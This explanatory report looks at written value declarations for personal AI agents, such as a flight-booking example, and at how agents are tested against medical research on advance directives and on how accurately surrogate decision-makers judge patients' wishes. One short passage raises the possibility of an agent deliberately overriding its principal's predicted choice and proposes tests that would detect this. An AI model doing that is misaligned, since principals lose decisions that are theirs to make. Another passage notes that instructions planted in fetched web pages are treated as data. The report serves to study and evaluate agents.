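# Written value declarations as a way to instruct personal AI agents

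## What a value declaration is and why medicine has tested the idea

A value declaration is a text in which a person tells an AI agent, in advance, what they care about and how to act on it. Such texts matter because companies now offer personal agents, AI systems that act for one person, called the principal, in tasks such as buying, booking, replying or negotiating. Medicine has faced a similar problem since the 1970s, when American states began to give legal force to documents that guide treatment after a patient can no longer decide.

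Suppose a principal tells an agent, "I care about the environment and I am careful with money," and asks it to book a flight for a family visit. The agent finds a non-stop round trip that costs $420 and emits 400 kilograms of carbon dioxide per passenger, and a one-stop round trip that costs $290 and emits 480. (The figures are invented, though a detour and a second take-off usually burn more fuel.) The non-stop is better for the environment but more expensive, and the declaration doesn't specify how much the principal would pay to reduce emissions. Booking the non-stop means paying $130 to avoid 80 kilograms, or $1,625 a tonne. Some people who sincerely care about the environment would pay that and others would refuse, but most have probably never thought about what they would pay per tonne.

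The declaration leaves other gaps besides the price of carbon, which is the easiest to quantify. "Careful with money" could mean choosing the lowest fare, or a refundable fare that costs more now but protects against a loss later. Care for the environment might mean taking the train or staying at home, and it is unclear whether the agent may even suggest staying at home. The principal also hasn't said whether the agent should book at once or come back with two choices, or how strictly it should follow the wording if it finds a much better flight that seems to conflict with it. The agent therefore has to guess its leeway, which is how much freedom the principal gives it to depart from the written text.

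The *Model Spec* (2025) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out how the company's models should behave and includes an example close to this task. A user asks for a business trip to London, and in the approved reply the assistant lists its assumptions before buying anything, including a $4,000 budget and "I'll assume you prefer non-stop." The assumption about non-stop flights follows a general instruction to treat users as having goals like those of an average, reasonable person, so that the model need not ask trivial questions. This is a reasonable way to book a flight for a stranger, but people write value declarations for the cases where they differ from the average. A principal who would happily change planes to save $130 gets the wrong ticket unless they read the list and object.

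### Where these texts sit today

The simplest place to put a declaration is a settings field. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, text entered there applies immediately to all chats, with a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. The smaller limit is about 250 words, which is enough for a statement of values but hardly enough for a set of worked cases. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes a similar account-wide field for Claude, the company's AI model, and suggests filling it with preferred methods, common terms and typical scenarios. Mistral AI's *Set custom instructions* describes a field more closely tied to action, because the company's Work product includes the text in the context it uses to plan and execute every task.

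Stored memory is the second place a value declaration can be kept, though the principal may write almost none of it. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains. Users can read and correct a summary, but it leaves out some of what the system may use. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, named after the background process that builds this memory, explains that the company moved beyond saved notes because they go stale and capture only what someone thought to record. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that the company's scores for following remembered preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. OpenAI's example of what such a test checks is whether a user who once mentioned being vegetarian gets vegetarian meal suggestions. The scores are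 weak evidence about values, because a value such as care for the environment doesn't have the clear pass or fail that a dietary constraint does.

A third place to keep a declaration is the instruction file, which software developers use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads plain-text files named CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and one of them can hold personal preferences for every project on the user's machine. Most of the contents concern code, but the files are a well-documented example of standing written instructions to an agent that acts. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes them as "context, not enforced configuration". It advises users to stay under 200 lines, because Claude follows longer files less reliably, and to write instructions concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". If two rules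 contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. The flight declaration fails by these standards because neither half is concrete enough to verify and the two halves conflict in the case at hand. Anthropic directs users who need a guarantee to a hook, a separate mechanism that blocks an action whatever the model decides. Similarly, a principal with a hard spending limit would do better to set it on the payment card than to write it in a declaration.

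### How a model reads the text, and whose rules come first

The product places a written declaration in the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next output, along with the company's rules, the principal's request and any search results. This does not install values in the model. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, the instruction file arrives as a user message immediately after the system prompt, the opening block of instructions from whoever runs the product. Claude Code loads the file in full but does not reread it at every turn, so a mid-session edit may have no effect until the file loads again.

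McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, point out that AI companies train their own documents on model behaviour into the model and give them final authority over other instructions. The model therefore already has habits when it reads a principal's value declaration, and the developer has already decided which instructions take priority. OpenAI, for example, ranks instructions at five levels, each of which overrides those below it. The examples in the table apply this ranking to the flight.

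| Level | Who sets it | Example for the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, for every product | Stay within the scope of action the user agreed to |
| System | OpenAI, by product or type of user | Stricter rules for a teenager's account |
| Developer | The company that builds the booking app | Offer only this airline's flights |
| User | The principal | "I care about the environment and I am careful with money" |
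| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can override | A preferred tone for replies |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date this order to September 2025 and list no change to it in later updates, the latest in August 2026. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out a looser version for Anthropic's models. It gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (companies that build products on Claude; OpenAI's term is "developers"), then to users. It calls this "not a strict hierarchy", because users have some entitlements that no operator can remove. It also calls all three parties "principals", using the word more broadly than this report does.

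Under this ranking, a declaration overrides the model's defaults but not the operator's instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as a "best guess" for when nobody has stated a preference. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop instructs its agent not to bring up other stores, and the agent complies when a customer asks for a competitor's product. An airline could write the same rule, and its agent would then not mention the train to a principal who cares about the environment. The principal's later messages also take precedence over earlier ones, so "just get me the cheapest" overrides the declaration for that booking.

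The way a declaration reaches the agent also matters. OpenAI gives no authority by default to quoted text or to material that a tool fetches, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions inside a shared document as information. These rules are for security, since anyone can plant instructions in a web page. But an agent that merely comes across its principal's declaration in an online folder may also give it little weight, so it is safer for the principal to ask the agent directly to follow it.

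### The medical counterparts

Before personal AI agents existed, doctors already had to act for people they could not consult. *Dying in America* (2015), a review by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimates that about 40% of adult medical inpatients cannot make their own treatment decisions. In a study of people who died at 60 or older and faced treatment decisions in their final days, 70% could not take part in those decisions.

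An advance directive is a document in which a patient says how they want to be treated, or who should decide, if they can no longer decide. The living will is the kind that deals with treatment. It arose because breathing tubes, feeding tubes and powerful drugs had made it possible to keep people alive in conditions that some would not have accepted, and patients wanted a legal right to refuse treatment. California's Natural Death Act of 1976 was among the first laws to bind physicians to the written directives of their terminally ill patients. In 1990 Congress required every facility paid by the public insurers Medicare or Medicaid to ask patients whether they had a directive.

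A surrogate is a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot make them. Patients can appoint one in an advance directive, and American law then usually calls that person a health care agent. If no one has been appointed, the family commonly takes on the role. Patients may want to appoint someone because no document can cover every illness, while a person can respond to the facts at the time. Substituted judgment is the standard that a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. Lawyers and ethicists adopted it so that decisions would still be based on the patient's outlook rather than the surrogate's own preferences or a doctor's view of what is best.

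Two later designs were meant to fix the vagueness of early living wills, where a phrase such as "no heroic measures" could cover almost anything. A scenario-based directive records whether the patient would want specific treatments in specific situations, such as a ventilator during a coma with a small chance of recovery. A values history records what the patient values, sometimes with treatment instructions, so that a reader can reason from those values when no scenario fits. The sentence about the environment and money is a very short values history, while "Take the non-stop if it costs under $50 more" is closer to a scenario-based directive.

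The Institute of Medicine judged the living will "disappointingly ineffective", both at improving care near the end of life and at bringing it into line with informed preferences. That verdict covers several failures that should be separated before it is applied to AI. Many people never wrote anything down. In a 2012 California survey, 42% had talked about their wishes with a loved one and 23% had put them in writing. Some clinicians were unwilling to follow what patients wrote, and hospitals often had no process for recording it. An agent that loads the same file at every session largely avoids the recording problem, though it may still fail to comply. The difficulty of deciding what to write applies fully to AI agents. The Institute's committee called it "highly problematic" to determine in advance how one would want to be treated in some hypothetical future state. It recommended keeping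 the document but making repeated conversation and a well-prepared surrogate central.

Medicine is also useful because researchers can check the results. They can ask a patient who is still able to decide what they would choose in an imagined illness, ask the surrogate the same question, and compare the answers. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the surrogate's or agent's choice matches the principal's. It can overstate how well an agent knows the principal. If a principal takes the cheaper flight nine times in ten, an agent that always books the cheaper one scores 90% without knowing anything about the exceptions. Kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would be zero for that agent.

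Both measures treat the principal's actual choice as the right answer, which is open to dispute. Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* An assistant that copies a person's exact preferences may miss changes in them or keep the person in a poor routine, but one that follows an idealised version of those preferences may act in ways the person finds harder to understand.

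### How patients and users of AI agents differ

The biggest difference from a living will is that an AI agent can usually ask its principal what an unclear declaration means, whereas an unconscious patient cannot answer. This makes a weak text far less dangerous, but answering questions takes the principal's time. Kuilman and colleagues compare AI assistants with a human assistant who buys plane tickets and arranges visas, and note that one who needs constant checking adds to the employer's workload. OpenAI also warns that people who must confirm every trivial step may get into the habit of approving everything. Unlike a living will, a declaration for an AI agent therefore also needs to help the agent judge which questions are worth interrupting its principal for.

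Many of the decisions are also small and reversible. A poor choice of hotel spoils a weekend, so a principal can start with a rough text and see how it works. But small decisions get little scrutiny, and an agent could overpay by $15 on every purchase for a year without anyone noticing. Some actions can't be undone. OpenAI lists ticket purchases, sent emails and deleted files among the side effects that call for care, and in its example of tidying an inbox, the approved plan is to archive old messages instead of deleting them. The difference in scale limits what AI designers can borrow from medicine. Medical studies concern a few grave treatments, and a format that works for choices about ventilators may work better or worse for the hundred minor decisions an agent makes in a month.

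Frequent feedback is probably the strongest advantage that value declarations for AI agents have over those in medicine. A living will may be used only once, when its writer can no longer correct it, whereas the principal of a booking agent sees the ticket the same day. Anthropic recommends adding a line to the instruction file whenever Claude gets something wrong twice, and the same habit would catch some changes in what the principal wants. But principals seldom see the flights the agent passed over, so some mistakes never draw a complaint. A declaration revised after every complaint will also fit those complaints whether or not it predicts anything else. A fair test therefore needs a decision that played no part in writing or correcting the declaration.

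Patients have an advantage over users of AI agents because their declarations can be interpreted by people who know them. A daughter who reads "no heroic measures" fills in the rest from decades of knowing her parent. OpenAI concedes that an AI assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. A declaration written for an agent therefore needs to be more complete, since an omission that a relative would barely notice can cause the agent to fall back on the average person's tastes. The difference is smaller than it looks, because relatives also misjudge what patients want and an agent can draw on stored memory or a preference predictor. A preference predictor is a statistical or AI model that estimates what a person would choose, for example from the choices of similar people. It can fill gaps in the declaration, but users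 with unusual values have the most to lose from its estimates.

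## Measuring whether an agent decides as its principal would

Medical researchers usually test surrogates by giving the same imaginary cases to patient and surrogate separately and counting how often the surrogate predicts the patient's answer. An early study, *Substituted judgment*, used this method to compare chronically ill elderly patients with their close relatives and primary care providers on a decision about resuscitation. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) gives a typical case. A major stroke has left the patient in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. The decision is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stops.

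An AI agent could take the surrogate's place without any change to the method. The principal and the agent would each choose from the same lists of flights.

In medicine, the method has an unavoidable weakness because nobody can ask an unconscious patient what they want now. Researchers have to judge surrogates' answers against what the patient said earlier about a state they had only imagined. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that the method also overstates surrogates' accuracy, since they answer without the stress and sorrow of a real decision.

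### How accurate surrogates are

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies that used this method. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice 68% of the time, while a coin toss would be right 50% of the time on yes-or-no questions.

The review also found that surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than those assigned by law, which in most American states works down a fixed list of relatives. Discussing treatment with the patient beforehand made no difference to surrogates' accuracy either. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates.

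More recent work on dementia has found similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies in which surrogates predicted preferences for care with dementia or another cognitive impairment. Median accuracy was 71%, and about half of the studies reported between 64% and 75%. The highest figure, 100%, came from eight pairs who had only three kinds of care to choose from.

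One of the studies they list, by Whitlatch and colleagues (2009), is especially relevant to value declarations because it covered values instead of treatments. Surrogates in 267 pairs generally knew which values mattered to the patient, but underestimated how much 16 of the 24 items mattered. Similarly, the agent that books the flight knows that its principal cares about the environment, but not how much.

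Even couples who have lived together for years often mispredict each other's wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) had 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 and over predict their partners' answers to 14 questions about the end of life. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% gave exactly the right answer. Some of the errors were small, because most questions used a four-point scale and "important" counted as wrong if the partner had said "very important". But even when such near misses counted as correct, 42% were wrong about whether their partner cared about choosing where to die. More than 80% of respondents believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who felt sure were somewhat more accurate, but confidence was a much weaker sign of accuracy than respondents supposed.

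### Whether discussion helps

The finding that discussion makes no difference is surprising, and a 1998 study by Sulmasy, listed by Clayton and colleagues, contradicts it. Among its 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had talked about end-of-life care in detail with the surrogate. Clayton and colleagues also list a larger 2008 study by Moorman, with 2,750 pairs, in which discussion was associated with less uncertainty among surrogates but not with fewer errors. Neither study settles whether discussion itself improves predictions, because people who talk about death in detail probably differ in other ways from people who don't.

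A randomised trial avoids that problem. In *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, Song, Manatunga and colleagues (2024) enrolled 426 pairs, each a dialysis patient and their surrogate, and randomly assigned whole clinics to a structured conversation or to usual care. A trained health worker led the conversation, which typically took an hour. Patients and surrogates answered the same two scenarios before the conversation and two weeks after it, one about a severe complication and one about advanced dementia. A pair counted as agreeing only if the patient and surrogate gave the same definite answer as each other in both scenarios. Agreement rose from 42% to 61% in the conversation group and from 39% to 50% in the control group.

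The improvement is probably real but smaller than the difference between the first pair of numbers. The control group improved by 11 points without the conversation, perhaps because the questions prompted people to talk. The trial also lacked follow-up answers from 49 of the 231 pairs in the conversation group, compared with 8 of 195 in the control group, and the missing pairs may have been those that benefited least from the conversation. Patients also answered again, so some pairs may have come to agree because the patient's own view had become clearer. Because the scenarios were the same both times, the result doesn't show that surrogates would do better on a new case.

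A smaller trial in Portugal found differences in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant. Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022), in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, randomised 60 pairs of palliative care patients and their surrogates and analysed the 58 that stayed in the trial. In one group, a doctor went through the patient's answers with both of them. A month later, agreement had risen on 8 of 12 questions in that group and on 3 of 12 in the control group.

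Most plausibly, a detailed conversation about particular decisions helps a surrogate somewhat, while merely having talked about the subject does little. Separate trials have tested whether a written document helps.

### Why raw agreement misleads

All of these percentages can overstate what surrogates know, just as an agent can score 90% by always booking the cheaper flight. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) show how large the overstatement can be in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a stroke study with the same main title as the 2006 review. They interviewed 200 patients who had come to an emergency department for something other than a stroke, and the companion each patient named as surrogate. The first scenario offered a choice between the clot-dissolving drug tPA and no treatment.

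The patient and the surrogate both chose the drug in 191 of 200 pairs (95.5%). Only the patient chose it in 4 pairs (2%), only the surrogate chose it in another 4 (2%), and both refused it in 1 (0.5%). Their answers therefore matched in 192 pairs (96%).

Now suppose the surrogates had known nothing about their own patients and had said yes at random, at the same overall rate of 97.5%. The patients also said yes 97.5% of the time. Both would then say yes in 0.975 × 0.975, or 95.06%, of pairs, and both would say no in 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.06%. Chance alone would make them agree in about 95.1% of pairs. Kappa takes the improvement over chance and divides it by the largest improvement possible:

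κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, so the surrogates' 96% agreement was less than a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. Of the five patients who would have refused the drug, the surrogates identified one.

Bryant and colleagues think kappa understates agreement here. They call the result a "kappa paradox", in which kappa is low because nearly everyone gives the same answer, and they prefer another statistic, AC1. AC1 calculates chance agreement differently, putting it at about 5% in this scenario instead of 95%, which gives a score of 0.96. They are right that kappa is unstable with so few refusals. If one more surrogate had correctly predicted that a patient would refuse, kappa would have risen from 0.18 to about 0.35.

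A hospital deciding whether to accept a companion's consent to the drug can reasonably use the 96% figure, but the five refusals are nearly all the evidence of whether the companion understands this particular patient. In the Portuguese trial, the question about effective painkillers was even less informative. In one group, every patient and surrogate said yes, which leaves kappa undefined. In the other, they agreed 97% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

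The disagreement between the two statistics disappears when people's answers are more evenly split. In Bryant and colleagues' fourth scenario, 58% of patients said yes to a place in a clinical trial that would shift participants towards whichever treatment was doing better. Surrogates matched the patients' answers 49% of the time, with a kappa of −0.02 and an AC1 of −0.01, so they did no better than chance on either measure. A good test therefore needs cases on which people differ. These are also the cases where a person's values matter most. As *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out in discussing AI preference predictors, doctors could simply default to the best treatment if one were clearly best.

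### Why surrogates get it wrong

One cause of error is projection, in which surrogates use their own wishes as a guide to the patient's. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, measured this in 90 pairs of relatives recruited through a specialist hospital in Saudi Arabia. Each person ranked 47 statements about the end of life, first for themselves and then as they thought their relative would. The predictions correlated at 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking but only 0.42 with the relative's. Controlling for the predictor's own ranking reduced the second correlation to 0.26. Participants still rated their confidence as surrogates at 3.35 out of 4 on average.

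Projection makes some sense because relatives often share a religion, an upbringing and many opinions. The drop from 0.42 to 0.26 roughly measures how much those shared views helped. But projection fails when the patient's view differs from the surrogate's.

Surrogates can also know what a person values and still misjudge how much risk that person would take for it. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) asked 12 couples about treatments for a fatal illness. The chance of full recovery ranged from 90% down to 10%, and failure meant death, being bedbound or permanent unawareness, depending on the scenario. Most participants said that they and their partners would rather die than live with a severely reduced quality of life, but participants differed widely in the chance of recovery they required. One would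 accept 10%, another stopped at 50%, and a third wanted at least 80%. Batteux and colleagues conclude that surrogates may have misjudged their partner's tolerance for risk more than their partner's view of the outcomes. The sample is small, but the point applies readily to value declarations, since two people could write the same sentence about quality of life and want opposite decisions about a treatment with a 30% chance of recovery.

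Some mismatches among the same couples had nothing to do with ignorance. On average, people accepted treatment for their partner when the odds were about nine percentage points worse than they would accept for themselves. Some wanted to give their partner a fighting chance, and others admitted they did not want to lose them. One woman said of her husband, "I'm willing to risk that lower percentage, but I don't think he would." She seems to have predicted his choice and then overridden it. Batteux and colleagues cite earlier experiments with the same pattern, in which people avoided a risk of death more for someone else than for themselves, even though they predicted that the other person felt as they did.

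An agent may depart from its principal's choice because it predicted that choice wrongly or because it deliberately overrode it, and the standard method usually records both as the same error. A test can separate them by asking the agent in one run what the principal would choose and letting it act in another. If the prediction is right but the action is wrong, a clearer description of the principal's values is unlikely to help.

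### The average person's choice as a baseline

If surrogates partly project their own views, a rule that ignores both the surrogate and the individual patient might predict the patient's wishes as well as a surrogate does. *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (Smucker, Houts and colleagues, 2000) tested a rule that predicts each patient will want whatever most patients want. In the study, 401 outpatients aged 65 and over and the surrogates they had chosen recorded preferences for four treatments in nine illness scenarios. Surrogates were no more accurate than the rule, and neither an advance directive nor a discussion of treatment changed their accuracy.

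In *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002) questioned healthy older outpatients and their surrogates three times over two years. This time the majority rule predicted the patients' preferences better than the surrogates did. Adding facts such as the patient's age and sex did not change this advantage. But the rule needed updating after two years, because 4 of its 27 items no longer met the threshold for inclusion and 5 new ones did. Every change was towards refusing treatment.

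For the stroke study, the table similarly compares the surrogates' accuracy with that of a rule that always gives the answer most patients gave. The rule's scores and the last column are calculated from the counts that Bryant and colleagues report.

| Choice | Most patients chose | Surrogates right | Majority rule right | Surrogates who departed from the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | Drug | 96% | 97.5% | 5, of whom 1 was right |
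| Drug or clot-removal procedure | Drug | 87% | 90.5% | 11, of whom 2 were right |
| Drug or standard clinical trial | Drug | 74% | 78.5% | 27, of whom 9 were right |
| Drug or adaptive clinical trial | Trial | 49% | 58% | 100, of whom 41 were right |

The last column shows why the rule outscores the surrogates. A surrogate who gives the majority answer scores the same as the rule, so their scores differ only when the surrogate departs from that answer. With two options, surrogates as a group beat the rule only if more than half of their departures are right, and in all four scenarios fewer than half were.

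This comparison slightly favours the rule, because the rule takes the majority answer from the same patients whose choices it then predicts. With a 58% majority, nobody could have been confident beforehand which answer most patients would give. In their 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues avoided this problem by building a rule from published surveys and applying it to scenarios from earlier surrogate studies. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the 68% in the 2006 review, probably because the scenarios that the rule could handle were easier. Many scenarios described the prognosis only in words such as "unlikely", and for these the researchers had the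 rule predict that patients would want treatment if the description was positive and refuse it if the description was negative.

The Swiss couples did no better against this baseline. In Meier and colleagues' data, 94.6% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging treatment if doctors thought they were unlikely to regain the capacity to decide, yet only 81.3% correctly predicted their partner's answer. Across the three treatment questions, always giving the majority answer would get about 2.2 right on average, while the partners got 1.9. The partners could also answer "no idea", which scored nothing. If they had tossed a coin in those cases, they would have about matched the baseline, which is still a poor result for people who have shared a household for years.

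Hospitals still should not treat every patient as the average one. One survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite found that 75% of adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A majority rule gets everyone else wrong, always in the same direction. People in the minority have the most reason to write down their wishes, and surrogates did not reliably identify them either. In the stroke study, surrogates recognised 9 of the 43 patients who wanted to join the standard clinical trial.

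### What a declaration has to beat

These results imply that a value declaration should be tested with two comparisons. The agent should match its principal's choices more often with the declaration than without it, and more often than guessing the majority choice would. The first comparison is needed because a model without a declaration already makes reasonable assumptions, such as the preference for a non-stop flight in OpenAI's example. The second is needed because even people who know the principal well can be less accurate than a guess based on the majority choice.

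An agent's accuracy alone doesn't show whether its declaration works well. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent with a declaration matches its principal on 80 of 100 test bookings. If the same agent matches on 79 without the declaration, the declaration has achieved almost nothing. If always booking what most travellers choose matches on 85, the principal would do better to delete the declaration and have the agent do that.

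It also helps to look separately at the bookings where the declaration changed the agent's choice. As with the surrogates, when there are two options, the declaration raises accuracy only if more than half of those changes are right. A vague declaration such as "I care about the environment" could easily fail this test, because it might push the agent towards the expensive flight every time when the principal would pay the difference one time in four.

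However, accuracy counts every mistake equally, and a principal may care about some mistakes more than others. Someone might accept several slightly worse hotel bookings if the agent never booked a flight they would be ashamed to have taken. A tester can allow for this by asking the principal how much each mistake would matter and reporting the serious ones separately.

A tester also needs to know what the average person would choose. In end-of-life care, researchers could take this from national surveys or from the other patients in a study. For flights and hotels, a tester can give the same bookings to a group of other people, ideally with similar incomes and facing similar prices, and record what most of them choose. If a student's agent were compared with a group of business travellers, almost any declaration by the student would look useful, because the group's choices would be a poor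 guide to the student's.

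## Choosing what to write: values, goals or answers to specific cases

A declaration can predict a principal's decisions better than the majority choice does only if its words are related to those decisions. If people who write "I am careful with money" take the cheaper flight no more often than people who don't, an agent can't use that sentence to predict which flight someone would take, however carefully it reads the declaration. Medical researchers have tested this relationship by collecting a general statement and a set of particular treatment choices from each person, then checking whether the statement predicts the choices. Nobody has to interpret the statement in these tests, so misreading can't explain a poor result.

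### What the forms ask for

The shortest form is a general instruction, such as the standard living will's refusal of treatment that would only prolong dying. Few people add more specific instructions. Teno, Licks and colleagues (1997), in *Do advance directives provide instructions that direct care?*, examined the directives in seriously ill patients' medical records. Two thirds were powers of attorney, which appoint a surrogate, and most of the rest were standard living wills. Only 13% contained additional medical instructions, and only 36 documents, about one in twenty, included anything specific about life-sustaining treatment.

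Ready-made wording can also push people towards an answer. Smith (2010) objects that the common phrase "only prolonging the process of dying" is prejudicial and steers people towards refusing treatment. A shopping app that offered "I avoid wasteful spending" as a box to tick would have the same problem, because hardly anyone favours waste.

*The Values History* (Doukas and McCullough, 1991) sets out a form with two parts. In the values section, the patient first chooses between length of life and quality of life, then marks the statements on a list that matter most to them and can add their own. The list includes "I want to maintain my capacity to think clearly" and "I do not want to be an unnecessary burden on my family."

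The directives section then goes through treatments one at a time, from resuscitation and the respirator to feeding tubes, medication and dialysis. For most, the patient can accept the treatment, refuse it or ask for a trial, which ends after a fixed time or when the doctor judges that the treatment isn't helping. Doukas and McCullough included trials because doctors often can't tell in advance whether a ventilator will benefit a particular patient, but can withdraw it later. The patient also explains each directive using the values they marked earlier, which lets the doctor notice values that conflict. Doukas and McCullough expected the whole process to take up to five visits or a year.

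A second values history, from the University of New Mexico, uses open questions. It began with volunteers who served as guardians for hospital patients without family. These patients had almost certainly never given medical instructions, so the volunteers asked about their lives instead. The later version, which people fill in themselves, has questions such as "What makes you laugh/cry?" and "What do you fear most?", and invites them to write their own eulogy. Gibson (1990), in *Reflecting on Values*, argues that other directives collect medical conclusions about situations the writer has never been in, whereas a values history collects the premises, "the only information that is real and not hypothetical". This is a good reason to trust the answers as a description of the person, but it doesn't show whether they predict the person's choices.

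The Medical Directive, which Linda and Ezekiel Emanuel published in 1989, asks about specific cases instead. It describes four situations: a coma with a chance of recovery, a persistent vegetative state, dementia, and dementia with a terminal illness. For each one, the patient says which treatments on a list they would want. It is much quicker than Doukas and McCullough's process. In *Advance directives for medical care*, Emanuel, Barry and colleagues (1991) gave it to 405 outpatients in Boston and 102 members of the public, who took a median of 14 minutes to complete it.

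Some later material mixes the two approaches. *Your Life, Your Choices* (Pearlman, Starks and colleagues, 1997), a workbook written for the American veterans' health service, included a page headed "What makes your life worth living?", on which readers rated conditions such as using a wheelchair or depending on a feeding tube on a scale from "difficult, but acceptable" to "not worth living". On another page, they said whether they would put up with two or three months of severe side effects if the chance of regaining their current health was over 80%, then 50%, 20% and under 2%. The answers show the point at which a person would stop accepting treatment. Batteux and colleagues' couples seemed to lack this kind of information about each other.

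The right-hand column of the table gives an invented equivalent of each kind of item for an agent that books travel.

| Kind of item | Medical example | Equivalent for a booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction | Withhold "heroic means" | "Be sensible about cost" |
| Value statement | "I want to maintain my capacity to think clearly" | "I want to arrive rested" |
| Open question about values | "What do you fear most?" | "What has ruined a trip for you?" |
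| Specific case | Dialysis during a coma with a chance of recovery: yes or no | Non-stop at $420 or one-stop at $290 for a family visit |
| Threshold | Severe side effects for an 80%, 50%, 20% or 2% chance of recovery | The smallest saving for which you would change planes |

Patients seem to like both values-based and treatment-based forms. In a comparison published in 2002, researchers at two clinics in Pittsburgh randomly gave outpatients aged 55 or over either the Medical Directive or a values history designed by Pearlman. They interviewed 25 people from each group by telephone. Of those who completed the Medical Directive, 84% thought it would give them control over their end-of-life care, compared with 48% for the values history. But 20% worried that their answers would be hard to change later, compared with 4% for the values history. Everyone who completed the values history named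 a surrogate, compared with 79% of the Medical Directive group.

These groups are small, and more than half of the 275 patients approached refused to take part. The interviews also measured how the forms felt to use, and a person may feel in control after ticking forty boxes whether or not those answers help predict what they would want in a case the form doesn't cover.

### How well general statements predict particular choices

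Schneiderman and colleagues (1992) collected general instructions and specific treatment preferences from 104 seriously ill patients and found that the general instructions predicted the specific choices poorly (*Relationship of General Advance Directive Instructions to Specific Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences in Patients with Serious Illness*). These patients had more reason than most to have thought about treatment, so it is hard to attribute the result to careless answers about a remote possibility.

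Data from a geriatric clinic in Oklahoma City suggest one reason for the poor prediction. Mold, Looney and colleagues (1994), in *Predicting the Health-Related Values and Preferences of Geriatric Patients*, reviewed the records of 178 patients who had filled in a modified version of Doukas and McCullough's form. Quality of life mattered more than length of life to 82% of them, yet 78% wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped and 76% wanted a respirator if they needed one. At least about 60% of the patients must therefore have both preferred quality and wanted resuscitation. Guessing that patients who preferred quality would refuse resuscitation would have been wrong for at least seven in ten of them.

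The patients' answers were consistent. The clinic asked about resuscitation in their current health, "this very minute here in my office", when most of them were still managing well at home and could reasonably hope that it would return them to a life they enjoyed. In the same survey, 85% considered a permanent vegetative state worse than death, so many would presumably have answered differently about resuscitation in that condition. The same value could therefore lead to different choices, depending on a situation that the value statement doesn't describe.

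*A multigenerational study on the correlation of values and advance directives* (1992), a small pilot study of Doukas and McCullough's form, compared values with directives across three generations of the same families. It also found an uneven link, with significant correlations mainly in the youngest generation. A pilot can easily miss a weak correlation, so older people's values may still be related to their choices, but the result suggests that the link is too weak to assume.

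Another difficulty is that two people can mean different things by the same words, even when both are sincere. Pearlman and colleagues illustrate this with two religious women who both believe that life is sacred. One wants doctors to keep her alive as long as possible, and the other wants nothing done just to prolong her life. In another example, a couple had agreed for fifty years that they would never want to live "like a vegetable". When they finally discussed it, they found that the wife meant being unable to take care of herself, while her husband meant that his brain had stopped working and machines were keeping his body alive. These stories are teaching examples and not data.

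### Goals work best at the extremes

A goal of care is what treatment should achieve, such as prolonging life or keeping the patient comfortable. It is more specific than a value and less specific than a treatment choice. Some doctors hoped patients could state one goal and leave the choice of treatments to the medical team.

In *Can Goals of Care Be Used to Predict Intervention Preferences in an Advance Directive?* (1997), Fischer, Alpert and colleagues compared 716 physicians' stated goals with their choices about 11 treatments in 6 scenarios. Goals at the extremes predicted the choices, but goals in the middle, such as "quality of life", often didn't.

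It makes sense that the extreme goals do better. Someone who wants only comfort will refuse almost everything designed to prolong life, and someone who wants life prolonged no matter what will accept almost everything. Quality of life as a goal doesn't settle which treatments to accept. A person with that goal might accept antibiotics and refuse a ventilator, or accept both for a week, depending on how they expect each treatment to turn out.

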